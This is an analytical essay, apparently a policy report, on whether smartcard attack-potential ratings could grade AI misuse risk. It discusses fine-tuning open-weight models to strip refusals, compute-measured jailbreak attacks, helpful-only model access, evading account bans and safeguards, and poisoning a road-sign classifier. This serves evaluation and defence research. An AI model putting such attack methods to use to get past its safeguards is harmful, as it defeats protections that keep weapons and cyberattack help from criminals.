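The further training substantially improved many of the biology scores, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. The trained model still scored below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, where it beat o3 by one point. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for biological risk. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology, the trained model performed about as well as o3. It scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model, with web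 browsing enabled for DeepSeek.

In cybersecurity, the training made little difference. Scores on the hardest set of practice challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor use of time and tools, which specialised training did not fix.

Extra computation at run time did not help much either. In biology, the researchers had many copies of the model vote on an answer, but this brought no improvement. In cybersecurity, none of the other methods they tried added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker could afford that many attempts in private, for example when searching public code for weaknesses. On somebody else's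 live system, hundreds of failed attempts might attract attention, so the risk of discovery would limit the attacker there, not the price.

These results influenced OpenAI's decision to release the model. They are good evidence that a large budget did not make this model much more dangerous, but weaker evidence about the worst case. Wallace and colleagues had fairly small training datasets and used simple tools. They also did not train the rival open-weight models further, which probably made gpt-oss look stronger relative to them. AISI's later tests suggest that the small benefit from longer runs in cybersecurity was typical of models released before November 2025.

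A grade for computation could not have predicted the difference between biology and cybersecurity, because the assumed adversary and budget were the same in both. The researchers also used OpenAI's most effective training methods, so someone with the same budget but ordinary skills might have achieved less.

### Measuring risk against computation

Most tests of safeguards allow an attacker a fixed number of attempts and report how often the attack succeeds. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) object that this treats all attempts as requiring the same resources. They compare attacks by the total number of arithmetic operations the computer performs over all the steps of an attack. A model needs roughly 2*NL* operations to process text once, where *N* is its number of parameters and *L* is the number of tokens. For example, a model with 8 billion parameters needs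 about 4 trillion operations to process 250 tokens.

They then plot a risk-compute curve, which shows the share of harmful requests that have succeeded against the average computation spent on each. Two measures summarise the curve:

- **Compute to 50% risk** is the average computation at which an attack first succeeds on half of the requests. If it never does so within the permitted attempts, the value is infinite.
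- **Average efficiency** describes how much risk the attack produces for the computation spent. A high value means that the attack achieves a lot even on a small budget.

The researchers tested ten models with three known types of attack, each limited to ten attempts per request. On one model without safety training, all three attacks eventually succeeded on every request, so they would have the same ordinary success rate. But the most demanding attack needed 6.4 times as much computation as the least demanding to reach 50% risk.

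Model size mattered much more for some attacks than for others. The largest model in one family had about 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. Reaching 50% risk on the largest took 20 times as much computation as on the smallest with the most demanding attack, but only 2.8 times as much with the least demanding. A smartcard evaluator would care mainly about the second figure, because a product's rating depends on the easiest attack that works.

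Safety training also had uneven effects on the computation needed for an attack. In one model family, models from later stages of training took less computation to attack than one from an earlier stage. Extra safety training on another model increased the computation needed for some attacks and reduced it for one. For a single model, the computation needed varied about fivefold between categories of harm, so one figure for the whole model would have hidden this difference.

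Ehghaghi and colleagues compare their approach to the "work factor" in traditional security, which is the computational effort needed to break a system. Of these studies, theirs comes closest to grading the effort an attack takes, but it measures only computation. An attack that took months to invent and seconds to run would appear to need very little effort. The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the researchers did not try attacks designed around a particular defence, which would probably have needed less computation. They also counted every success equally, however useful the answer would be to a criminal.

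None of these differences in computation would change an attack's ENISA equipment class. Every experiment ran on a single data-centre graphics card. Even the most demanding attacks took three to ten hours for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request.

### Why rented computation fits poorly into equipment classes

Price classes work fairly well for laboratory instruments because they separate attackers who can get an instrument from those who can't. Partial access is usually no use to an attacker who needs, for example, a focused ion beam to cut and alter the circuits on a chip. Computation can be bought in any amount, and in AISI's tests even a small increase in the budget raised the chance of success slightly, so no particular price separates attackers who can carry out the attack from those who can't.

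It is also unclear whether an evaluator should use the purchase price of the equipment or the customer's bill. The servers behind a large commercial model probably cost far more than €200,000, so every customer would count as using bespoke equipment if the evaluator went by purchase price. Going by the bill, which may be $10 for a run, would put almost every customer in the standard class. ENISA's allowance for rental suggests using the bill, but the equipment class would then hardly distinguish between actors.

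Everything above €200,000 is rated "bespoke", and renting more of the same processors would not raise the rating to "multiple bespoke". The adversary in OpenAI's study, with a seven-figure budget, would therefore be in the same class as a state with a thousand times that budget.

Another difficulty is that the cost of further training may not recur when someone repeats an attack. A second smartcard attacker still needs the instruments. A second attacker using a modified model still has to pay to run it, but can download it if somebody has published it. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published versions of many open-weight models that don't refuse requests. The smartcard rules offer a partial precedent. If an attacker develops complex software while finding an attack, ENISA lets evaluators count it either as bespoke equipment or through the time and expertise it took,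 but not again when someone repeats the attack.

One answer to most of these problems is to replace the purchase price with the total amount an actor spends, which would deal with both rental and very large budgets. RAND's actor categories and Magic's description of an attacker already include a budget. But smartcard laboratories don't use total spending as a factor, so their experience of classing microscopes and lasers would help little in setting the steps.

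### How quickly a price goes out of date

Even a well-chosen price would not stay accurate for long, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly this happens for training. They first combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability *C* depends on its training computation *F* as follows:

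*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

Here *k* describes how much extra computation helps, and *b* describes the quality of the training methods. The average *k* was 0.168 across three families of Meta's Llama models; within each family, the methods stayed the same while the computation varied. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

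Suppose that training a model to a certain capability costs €200,000, the top of ENISA's specialised class. At this rate, if the price of computing stayed the same, it would cost about €33,000 a year later and less than €6,000 after two years. The cost would fall below the specialised class after about 20 months.

The estimate is very uncertain. Across the three families, the yearly reduction ranged from none to a factor of 50. For only the models with the most efficient methods, Ho and colleagues found a central estimate of about nine. These figures describe training a model from scratch, and the compute needed to adapt an open-weight model might fall at a different rate. An actor who downloads such a model also doesn't need the compute for the original training, and newer open-weight models keep appearing.

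AISI points out that as the price per token falls, more people can afford large token budgets, so they may gain access to capabilities that were once too expensive.

Supporters of the smartcard method can reasonably reply that instruments get cheaper too, and that the rules allow for it. ENISA expects to revise its equipment tables from time to time, partly because of growing computing power, cheaper tools and better availability. An AI committee could do the same, but smartcard revisions have been slow by the standards of AI. ENISA's web page for the rules dates the previous version to April 2024 and the current one to December 2025, nearly 20 months apart. At Ho and colleagues' central estimate, the cost of training to a given capability would have fallen almost twentyfold in that time.

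An AI committee could publish new prices more often than that, but new prices alone would not correct ratings that evaluators had already issued. Results reported over a range of token budgets are easier to keep up to date, because a reader can apply the current price per token without repeating the tests. Evaluators would still have to rerun the model when better tools or prompts changed how many tokens it needed.

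## Access and inside knowledge

Anyone with enough money can buy more computation, but developers sell some kinds of access only to certain customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same model. Any customer can use Fable, which has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. Organisations must apply through a verification programme to use Mythos, the less restricted version.

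Premise 4 is that evaluators could grade differences like this one. Smartcard evaluators grade access on three separate factors: how many samples an attack needs, how secret the design information is, and whether the laboratory used a special copy of the product.

### Samples and secret information

An attacker may need more than one card because the attack works only some of the time, destroys cards before it succeeds, or combines information from several copies. ENISA scores the number of cards needed, whatever the reason. This count replaces the general Common Criteria method's "window of opportunity" factor, which reflects how much access an attacker needs and how likely somebody is to notice.

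For design information, the class depends on how well the developer protects it.

| Class | Who has the information inside the developer | Who else may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Anyone, including any customer |
| Restricted | The developer's staff, under its control | Other organisations that sign a non-disclosure agreement |
| Sensitive | Particular teams | Organisations with a strict need to know, under a specific contract |
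| Critical | Teams with a strict need to know | The same, but the developer keeps control of the information and only provides access to it |
| Critical+ | A few individuals | Normally nobody; the developer must first consult the certification body |

The same kind of circuit diagram could therefore be public for one chip and critical for another. A developer can't simply declare a document critical, because ENISA requires a site audit to check that sensitive and critical information is protected well enough. Sharing the information with authorised laboratories and certification bodies doesn't lower its class, so the developer loses no points for doing so.

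### Open samples, step by step

Suppose an evaluator wants to disturb a chip with a laser at the exact moment it checks a PIN. The evaluator has to try a huge number of positions, timings and energy levels, and the card may disable itself when it detects an attack. With an open sample, the evaluator can run test software with some protections off, find the chip's weak spots without losing the card, and then target those spots on the real product.

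In a sample with known secrets, the protections stay on, but the evaluator knows or chooses the key, so after recovering a few bytes they can check whether the attack is working.

The developer may switch off only some protections when making an open sample, and it does not alter the chip's hardware. If the product is an application on an already certified platform, the evaluator may remove the application's protections but not the platform's.

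ENISA's procedure has four main steps:

1. The laboratory explains why it needs the sample, describes how the attack would work without it, and estimates both scores. The developer and the certification body have to agree. They should refuse a laboratory that asks for open samples as a matter of routine.
2. The evaluator works out how an outsider could attack the real product, at least in theory, and scores that attack.
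3. The evaluator scores what the laboratory did with the special sample, as if it had completed the whole attack, and adds points for how hard the sample would be to obtain.
4. The lower score normally counts. ENISA expects the two to be close, and requires more analysis if they are not.

In the example below, the developer protects its open samples at the sensitive level. The attack is invented, but the points come from the current table.

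| Factor | Without the open sample | Points | With the open sample | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over one month | 5 | Under one week | 2 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Expert | 5 |
| Product knowledge | Restricted | 2 | Restricted | 2 |
| Ordinary samples | Over 100 | 3 | Under 10 | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 3 |
| Open sample | Not required | 0 | Sensitive | 5 |
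| Exploitation phase | Same in both cases | 9 | Same in both cases | 9 |
| Total | | 27 | | 26 |

The rating is 26. An open sample saves weeks of work and more than 90 cards, but the points for obtaining it cancel most of the saving. ENISA takes the lower score because an attacker might steal one or get it from a corrupt employee.

The exception applies when three conditions hold. The attack must be impractical without the sample, the sample must not be publicly available, and the developer must formally state that users can't reach the sample's special function on products in the field. The evaluator then discards the score calculated with the sample and treats the attack as not practical, which gives a High rating. If the developer later changes its statement, the product needs reassessment.

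Under this exception, the result in the example would rise from 26 points to High if the attack needed 2,000 ordinary cards instead of a few hundred, even though the laboratory had done exactly the same work. The rating would then depend on an estimate for an attack that nobody had carried out. ENISA also warns of the opposite mistake, in which an evaluator underestimates how much the sample helped and may fail a good product.

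### Sibling products

An attacker who can't get an open sample may be able to buy something nearly as useful, which ENISA calls a "sibling product". This is a product on the market that shares relevant features with the one under test but has fewer protections active or more functions available. Its maker may have designed it for a less demanding use. Sibling products are a particular concern with machine-learning attacks, because an attacker can train the software on one device and use it against another.

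Whenever the laboratory relies on a feature of an open sample, the developer must analyse whether a sibling product offers the same feature. If one does, the evaluator adjusts the points for the sample to reflect how easy the sibling is to get. If the sibling is on open sale but it isn't publicly known that it can replace the open sample, the evaluator uses the "restricted" level to account for the work of discovering this.

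In the example, this would reduce the points for the sample from five to two and the total from 26 to 23. The chip would fall from the Moderate band to Enhanced-Basic, and from AVA_VAN.4 to AVA_VAN.3, because a different product is available in shops.

### Kinds of access to an AI model

People can have at least five kinds of access to a model.

| Access | What the user can do | Who may have it |
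|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | Use the model through a chat page or programming interface, with all safeguards on | Any customer |
| Less restricted account | Use it with some safeguards relaxed | Organisations the developer has vetted |
| Helpful-only version | Use a version without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests | The developer's staff and some outside evaluators |
| Further training | Train the model on chosen data, often while it stays on the developer's servers | Some evaluators, and customers where the developer sells this service |
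| The parameters | Copy, run and change the model | The developer, and anyone if the model is open-weight |

The table's order depends on what the person wants, so it isn't a fixed ranking. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts evaluators' access into three depths. With black-box access, evaluators see only what the model produces. Grey-box access adds partial information from inside the model, such as the probability of each possible next word, or lets evaluators train the model on their own data. White-box access gives evaluators full access to the model's internal workings.

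Charnock and colleagues rank access by what an evaluator can learn, which is a sensible way to plan a test but a poor guide to what a criminal would find useful. A helpful-only model counts as black-box in their scheme because the evaluator still sees only outputs. An ordinary model with word probabilities counts as deeper access, but somebody planning an attack would surely prefer the helpful-only model.

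The information that a developer gives its evaluators is also graded as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. It covers training data, the released product's settings, and the developer's own test results and safety measures. For example, evaluators get a list of the safeguards at the minimal level and can test the filters directly at the comprehensive level.

Charnock and colleagues grade how much information an evaluator receives. ENISA's knowledge classes look similar, but a smartcard evaluator uses them to grade how hard it would be for an outsider to get the same information. An AI rating would need a measure of that difficulty, and few developers have had it audited.

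Information and access are also harder to separate for a model than for a card. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can use a model's word probabilities to work out details of its size and design, which developers often keep secret. A rating that gave points both for access to the probabilities and for knowledge of those details might count one obstacle twice.

### What outside evaluators have received

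In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute says that evaluators should have a helpful-only version of the model as well as the version the developer will release, the ability to switch safeguards on and off, and permission to train the model further. They also need technical discussions with the company's own testers. The institute wanted guarantees that companies would not log its tests, since a developer that knows the questions can prepare for them.

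In practice, evaluators often get less. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators usually have black-box access and limited information. Those who tested Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 had about a week or less. OpenAI told METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. This is useful reassurance, but a smartcard laboratory would expect to see the evidence.

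Giving evaluators more time can also create a problem, because a model may change so much over a month of testing that the released version differs from the one they had. Smartcard developers, by contrast, have to sell exactly what the laboratory tested.

People who test a model only after its release may end up testing its safeguards instead of the model itself. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the same series. Professional testers could not readily tell whether they were testing the full model or a less capable one under the same name. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%.

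These testers had a realistic view of what anyone with an ordinary account, including a criminal, would get. They could not show what the full model would do for someone with better access. In smartcard terms, they had the real product but no open sample.

### From a helpful-only model to a claim about outsiders

The developers' own testers have more privileged access. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which have identical parameters but different safeguards. Most of the people who tested whether the model could help with biological and chemical weapons used an earlier helpful-only version, with web search and research tools. Several automated biology scores also came from that version, because refusals would otherwise have made the model look less capable than it was.

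The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. It scored 0.58 on a test of practical virology with images, where human experts averaged 0.221. Biology experts who worked with the model gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the chemists rated it about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it zero.

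Anthropic then compared this evidence with two thresholds, each defined by the kind of actor the model would help. A model crosses the lower threshold if it significantly helps people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a known type of weapon. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the world-leading specialist a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. As a precaution, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold, but it judges that the model has not reached the higher one.

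Anthropic considers safeguards only after that. They include filters, checks on who may bypass the filters, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and protection against theft of the model's parameters. With these in place, Anthropic describes the risk from known types of weapon as low but not negligible. It gives this judgement in words, whereas a smartcard evaluator would score the same attack again for an outsider.

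Anthropic came closer to a two-sided result when it tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign. The helpful-only version remained well below the level needed to do so autonomously, and the fully trained version continued to refuse. The claim that the model lacks this capability therefore does not depend on its safeguards.

The opposite situation arose in June 2026, when Anthropic stated that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced threat actors. This claim is about outsiders with access that outsiders are not supposed to have. To estimate the risk, an analyst would also need to know how hard it would be for such a group to steal the model, pass the vetting or get past the safeguards.

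The phrase "without safeguards" has several meanings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of how well the model resists attempts to make it give harmful help. The testers removed the protections around the model, such as filters, but left its trained refusals in place. OpenAI says such a test measures only one layer of its protection. A helpful-only version of the model also lacks the trained refusals, so results from one kind of test can't replace results from the other.

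Developers can also be inconsistent about which safeguards a model has. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in one place and no safeguards in another. Safeguards were not completely removed from the helpful-only version either, since it still occasionally refused or underperformed on biology tasks. Smartcard evaluators have an advantage because their rules specify which protections an open sample may lack.

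Testers also learn little about novices from a privileged version if experts write all the questions. When novices are the actors of concern, the AI Security Institute suggests taking prompts from recorded sessions with them. In Anthropic's tests, users who knew enough to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, so the experts' ratings may not apply to novices.

### Accounts instead of cards

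Counting samples makes little sense for a model that runs as an online service. A second account reaches the same model as the first, so it gives the attacker no new information. For a service that exists only once, ENISA's formula would also give a limit of one sample, which would make every attack "not practical".

A blocked account is probably the best counterpart to a destroyed card. A smartcard attacker who ruins a card buys another, and the developer never finds out. A customer who sends suspicious requests to an AI company may lose the account, have to pass identity checks to open a new one, and attract police attention.

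*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, which describes a hypothetical developer, treats a blocked account as lost time for the attacker. In the main test, the developer does not block the people posing as attackers, but tells them when it would have blocked them and adds a penalty to the time they have spent. To work out how large the penalty should be, a separate team tries to get new accounts despite the identity checks. The paper allows for expert judgement where a criminal might use methods that testers legally can't.

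This seems to fit better than counting accounts, because replacing an account is hardly an obstacle if it takes a minute but may be a serious one if it requires a false identity. It also removes the need for a separate access row, at least for this kind of attacker.

Access to a service may also vary between customers. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it more cautious with users it has flagged as potentially high risk. An evaluator using an ordinary account will then get more help from the model than a flagged criminal would, and an evaluator using a flagged account will get less than a criminal who has not been flagged.

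An open-weight model is much more like a smartcard. The attacker has a copy, can take as long as necessary, and works where the developer can't see. Unlike with a smartcard, though, the number of samples is no obstacle, because copies are free and identical, and a failed experiment destroys nothing. The developer also can't recall downloaded copies. A rating that depended on blocking accounts or vetting customers would become irrelevant once the parameters were public.

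A smartcard is both the product under test and the attacker's target, but someone who misuses an AI model usually has a separate target and may have inside access to that instead. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of software developers who attack the critical infrastructure they work for. These developers already know the target, so evaluators learn little by testing whether the model can research it from outside. Evaluators should test whether the model can help an insider spread through the network without setting off standard security software.

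The insider in this example might have only an ordinary account with the AI company. A grade for access to the model would not measure the insider's main advantage, which is access to the victim.

### A calculation with and without safeguards

The analogy between smartcard certification and AI evaluation is strongest where evaluators get a privileged version of the product. A helpful-only model, like an open sample, lets testers get results they might not get from the product on sale, or not in the time available. In both fields, evaluators then have to work out what an outsider could do without that advantage.

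The uplift model in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* is a calculation of this kind. Its outsider is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The developer makes three estimates:

1. The risk if the AI assistant did not exist, based on how long the harm would take to achieve and how long novices would be willing to spend on it.
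2. The risk if novices had the assistant without safeguards.
3. The risk if they had it with safeguards, after adding the time needed to get past them.

The result is the difference between the third estimate and the first. The version without safeguards is also the standard for scoring answers in the safeguard tests. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected version would have given. This avoids counting an attack as a success merely because the model stopped refusing.

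Both methods compare a privileged case with a realistic one. A smartcard evaluator normally keeps the lower score, assuming that somebody may get hold of the special sample, whereas the safety case relies on the version with safeguards, much as if ENISA's exception were the rule. That is reasonable for a novice, who is unlikely to steal an unprotected model from a well-defended company. It is less reasonable for a state, and *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* requires the developer to show separately that the assistant poses no risk except through the help it gives to novices.

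## Whether points can be added and the table moved to other products

Even if evaluators could reliably grade expertise, time, computing power and access, they would still need to combine the grades into one rating. Smartcard evaluators do this by adding up points. The fifth premise of the case for adaptation is that this addition makes sense and that experts could recalibrate the table for a very different product. Experts have already adapted the table for payment terminals, microcontrollers and cars, and their changes show how well it transfers to other products.

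### What adding points assumes

The levels in the smartcard table are in order, since an expert is harder to find than a proficient attacker, who is harder to find than a layman. Statisticians call a scale that shows only order "ordinal". Any numbers that keep the order are equally correct on such a scale, whether 0, 1, 2 or 0, 5, 50, so a sum depends on which numbers were chosen. Adding points across factors also requires each step to have a meaningful size, and a point for time to represent as much difficulty as a point for equipment.

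The published tables assign different points to the same steps in expertise. In the smartcard table's identification phase, going from proficient to expert adds three points, and going from one expert to experts in several fields adds two. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), which covers products such as payment terminals, gives one and three points for those steps. Some of the difference may be real, because opening a casing takes different skills from attacking a chip. But the rulebook describes the skills at each level without explaining the sizes of the steps.

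The two invented attacks below show how different attacks can add up to the same total. The points come from the smartcard table, listed first for finding the attack and then for repeating it.

| Factor | Patient amateur | Points | Well-equipped team | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Over one month each time | 5, 8 | Under one week, then under one day | 2, 3 |
| Expertise | Proficient | 2, 2 | Expert, then proficient | 5, 2 |
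| Product knowledge | Public | 0, 0 | Critical, then public | 6, 0 |
| Samples | Over 100 each time | 3, 6 | Under 10 | 0, 0 |
| Equipment | Standard | 1, 2 | Bespoke | 5, 6 |
| Total | | 29 | | 29 |

Both attacks fall in the Moderate band. The amateur needs months of free time and hundreds of cards, while the team needs a machine worth more than €200,000 and some of the developer's most closely guarded documents. The equal totals mean the smartcard community considers these attacks equally difficult, a judgment that is hard to confirm or refute.

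A total also seems to imply that an attacker can make up for a shortage of one resource with more of another. Evaluators consider such trade-offs before they add any points. GlobalPlatform's *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025), a rulebook for microcontrollers, explains that an attacker might use standard equipment and take longer, or use custom equipment and finish sooner. Each option is a separate attack path, and the laboratory rates the one with the lowest total. The Joint Interpretation Library similarly requires evaluators to explain why an attacker could not replace critical information with extra time and expertise. The method can therefore work even if many attackers can't trade one resource for another, but the totals must rank the paths correctly, or the evaluator will pick the wrong one as the easiest.

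### Counting the same difficulty twice

One way to justify adding points is to treat them as a measure of rarity. Suppose that one potential attacker in 100 is an expert and one in 100 has access to a specialised laboratory. If the two are unrelated, only one in 10,000 has both. Adding points for each is then reasonable, because adding points corresponds to multiplying probabilities, as with logarithms. But if every expert works in such a laboratory, one in 100 has both, and the developer gets extra points for an obstacle that the expert has already overcome.

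The rulebooks don't interpret points this way, but they recognise that the factors are related. The Joint Interpretation Library notes an "implicit relationship" between expertise and equipment, because attackers with less expertise can make less use of the equipment they have. The exception it gives is that other people may build tools that need little expertise and distribute them freely. A capable AI model may be such a tool, so the relationship that holds among today's attackers could weaken.

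Double counting is easier to prevent within a single attack. Evaluators score the whole path at once because, as the Joint Interpretation Library points out, adding up separate steps would count the same tools and expertise several times. GlobalPlatform gives the example of two techniques that each take two days. Together they take four days, which is still under a week, so the combined attack earns no extra points for time. (GlobalPlatform gives the value for two days as three points, but its own table has two for identification and four for exploitation.)

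This rule works less well for long chains of software attacks. *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026) describes an attack that combined four weaknesses to take over a protected part of a Qualcomm phone chip. Finding each weakness would earn six to eight points on its own. Adding the four scores would give 24 to 32 points but count the same expert and the same equipment four times. If the evaluator scored the whole chain at once, only the time would accumulate. An expert with standard equipment who needed one to four months in total would earn 11 points.

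Eleven points seems low for an attack that depended on four separate discoveries all working. O'Donoghue notes that successful remote attacks on such systems are rare, and that most weaknesses turn out not to be exploitable. The smartcard table has no factor for the luck needed for every discovery to work. Cyberattacks by AI agents can also depend on a chain of discoveries, so an AI rating would probably have the same problem.

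### Alternatives to adding

Because of these problems, some researchers compare attacks without adding up points. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) lists the levels of time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment that each attack path needs. One path "dominates" another if it can cause at least as much damage and needs no higher level on any of the five factors. For example, reading a key through a debugging port that the manufacturer left open dominates recovering the same key by measuring the chip's power consumption, so the manufacturer should close the port before paying for power-analysis tests.

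This comparison uses only the order of the levels, so it stays valid whatever points anyone assigns. But it often gives no answer. For example, neither the patient amateur nor the well-equipped team in the earlier table dominates the other, because each needs less of something. A certification body that has to pass or fail a product would still need another rule.

Car engineers have also tried combining steps by taking the hardest one. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (Abouelnaga and Jakobs, 2023) describes how the EVITA project does this. Analysts add up points to rate the feasibility of each step from 1 to 5. An attack that needs all of its steps gets the rating of the least feasible one, and an attack that can succeed through any one step gets the rating of the most feasible. This method avoids counting anything twice, but it gives a chain of four hard steps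 the same rating as a single hard step.

Multiplication causes a different problem. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity score for software flaws, includes a measure of how easily someone can exploit a flaw:

*E* = 8.22 × *V* × *C* × *P* × *U*

*V* depends on whether the attacker works over a network or needs physical contact, *C* on the attack's complexity, *P* on the privileges the attacker needs, and *U* on whether a victim must act. The car security standard ISO/SAE 21434 includes this formula as one way to rate feasibility, with any result up to 1.05 rated "very low". For a physical attack, *V* is 0.20, and Breier and Hou calculate that *E* is then at most 0.91, whatever the other three values are. Every physical attack is therefore rated "very low", whether the key is behind an open debugging port or inside a well-tested security chip.

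Another option is to leave the numbers separate. Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, measured what it took to sabotage a neural network that recognises German road signs. They poisoned half of the training data, which cut the network's accuracy from 94% to 6%. The attack took 21 steps and 1,037 seconds, and used 9% of the computer's processor and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory. They wanted a single value for the attacker's effort but found no consistent way to combine steps, seconds and hardware use, so they report that each has to be interpreted individually.

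Schröder and Breier's study is the closest of these to a score for attacks on AI, and it argues against a single total. But it covers only one attack on a small network, and the difficulty of reaching a total came partly from using raw units, which smartcard evaluators avoid by converting everything into levels first. Schröder and Breier also added up unlike steps themselves, since their count of 21 treats choosing a hidden trigger and writing an optimisation function as equally hard.

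### The defence from agreed examples

Supporters of the smartcard method can reply that the points only have to put attacks in the right bands and don't have to be measurements. Similarly, a bank may add points for a customer's income and years at the same address, which have no common unit, and the total is still useful if it predicts who will repay. The industry group checked the smartcard points against many standard attacks that its members knew well.

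This is a good defence of the smartcard table as smartcard laboratories use it, but it is weaker than the banking comparison suggests. The smartcard group checked its scores against its own members' judgement, whereas a bank can check its scores against actual repayments. The defence also covers only products and attacks similar to the examples. GlobalPlatform includes worked ratings for microcontrollers, ranging from attacks too easy for its lowest tested level to attacks too hard for its highest. An AI committee would have to agree on a comparable set of attacks before its totals meant much.

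### How the tables differ

The table below compares the highest points for each factor in five versions. Where a cell has two numbers, the first is for finding an attack and the second for repeating it.

| Factor | General Common Criteria | Smartcards | Security boxes | Microcontrollers | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 19 | 6, 10 | 5, 7 | 5, 8 | 19 |
| Expertise | 8 | 7, 6 | 5, 6 | 5, 4 | 8 |
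| Product knowledge | 11 | 9, 5 | 3, 4 | 6, 5 | 11 |
| Samples | None | 3, 6 | 20, 20 | 3, 6 | None |
| Window of opportunity | 10 | None | 4, 5 | None | 10 |
| Equipment | 9 | 7, 8 | 7, 8 | 7, 8 | 9 |
| Total needed for the top result | 25 | 31 | 35 | 25 | 25 |

Time accounts for a third of the maximum total in the general Common Criteria table, which doesn't separate the two phases. In the smartcard table, it accounts for about a quarter, excluding open samples and packaging.

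The choice of table can decide whether a product passes. In Thiebeauld's example, extracting an AES key scored 26 points, so the chip failed at AVA_VAN.5. With the general values that Abouelnaga and Jakobs list, the same attack would score 4 points for taking up to a month, 6 for an expert, 11 for critical knowledge, 4 for specialised equipment and none for access, since the attacker holds the chip. The total of 25 is one point lower, but it is enough for the top result under the general thresholds, so the chip would pass at AVA_VAN.5. This is mostly because the general table gives almost twice as many points for secret documents.

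### Payment terminals and other security boxes

The Joint Interpretation Library wrote a separate table for security boxes, based on laboratories' experience and the industry's advice. The table covers payment terminals, tachographs, smart meters and hardware security modules, which store cryptographic keys for organisations. An attacker usually has to get through a casing full of sensors before reaching anything valuable.

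The authors kept the two phases, for the same reason as the smartcard industry, but changed several other things:

- An expert earns 5 points over the two phases, compared with 9 for smartcards.
- Samples earn points according to their condition. A terminal without its final software earns 1 point, one that works but can't process real payments earns 2, and a fully operational one earns 4. Evaluators multiply these by up to 5, depending on how many the attacker needs.
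- The window of opportunity returns, because somebody may notice an attacker who spends hours with a device.
- Time means working hours. If a computer runs unattended, evaluators count a third of the time that passes.

The formula for adding up sample points is plausible but can produce an odd result. Two terminals without final software and two working ones would earn 4.5 points, while four working terminals, which an attacker could use instead, would earn only 4. The better samples would then be rated as easier to get. The Joint Interpretation Library corrects this by telling evaluators to use the lower figure.

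### Microcontrollers

GlobalPlatform adopted the smartcard points almost unchanged for PSA Certified, a certification scheme for the chips in connected devices. It left out the factor for open samples because it assumes that attackers can obtain chips before anyone has loaded secrets onto them. A manufacturer that sells only locked chips may argue for extra points.

The main change is how much resistance a chip needs. At Level 2 it must resist every attack of up to 15 points, at Level 3 up to 20, and at Level 4 up to 24. These limits match the boundaries between the smartcard bands, so a Level 4 chip withstands the same scores as a smartcard in the Moderate band. None of the three levels requires the 31 points of a High smartcard rating. The scheme is designed mainly for software attacks that criminals could repeat on many devices. Laboratories have a fixed amount of time for each evaluation.

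This is the simplest transfer. It worked with few changes because a microcontroller, like a smartcard, is a chip that an attacker can buy, measure and disturb with a voltage pulse. GlobalPlatform still reserves the right to change the points if they don't suit the products.

### Software

The smartcard method fits software much less well, though software is closer to an AI model. O'Donoghue, who chairs GlobalPlatform's group of attack experts, says people use the method in places it was never meant for because there are few accepted alternatives.

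Phones and similar devices often have unique keys, unlike smartcards that share a key. Extracting one affects only that device, unless the attacker finds an easy way to repeat the attack on others. Remote attacks are usually a greater concern than physical ones, so the number of samples and the difficulty of removing a chip's packaging hardly matter. Manufacturers also update connected devices regularly.

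The group is still working out what to score instead. One idea is to split expertise into general skill at analysing software and experience with the particular type of product. The group is also considering whether to count conditions outside the attacker's control, such as whether the victim has to open a file. O'Donoghue lists AI agents as a new topic under the time needed to find a weakness.

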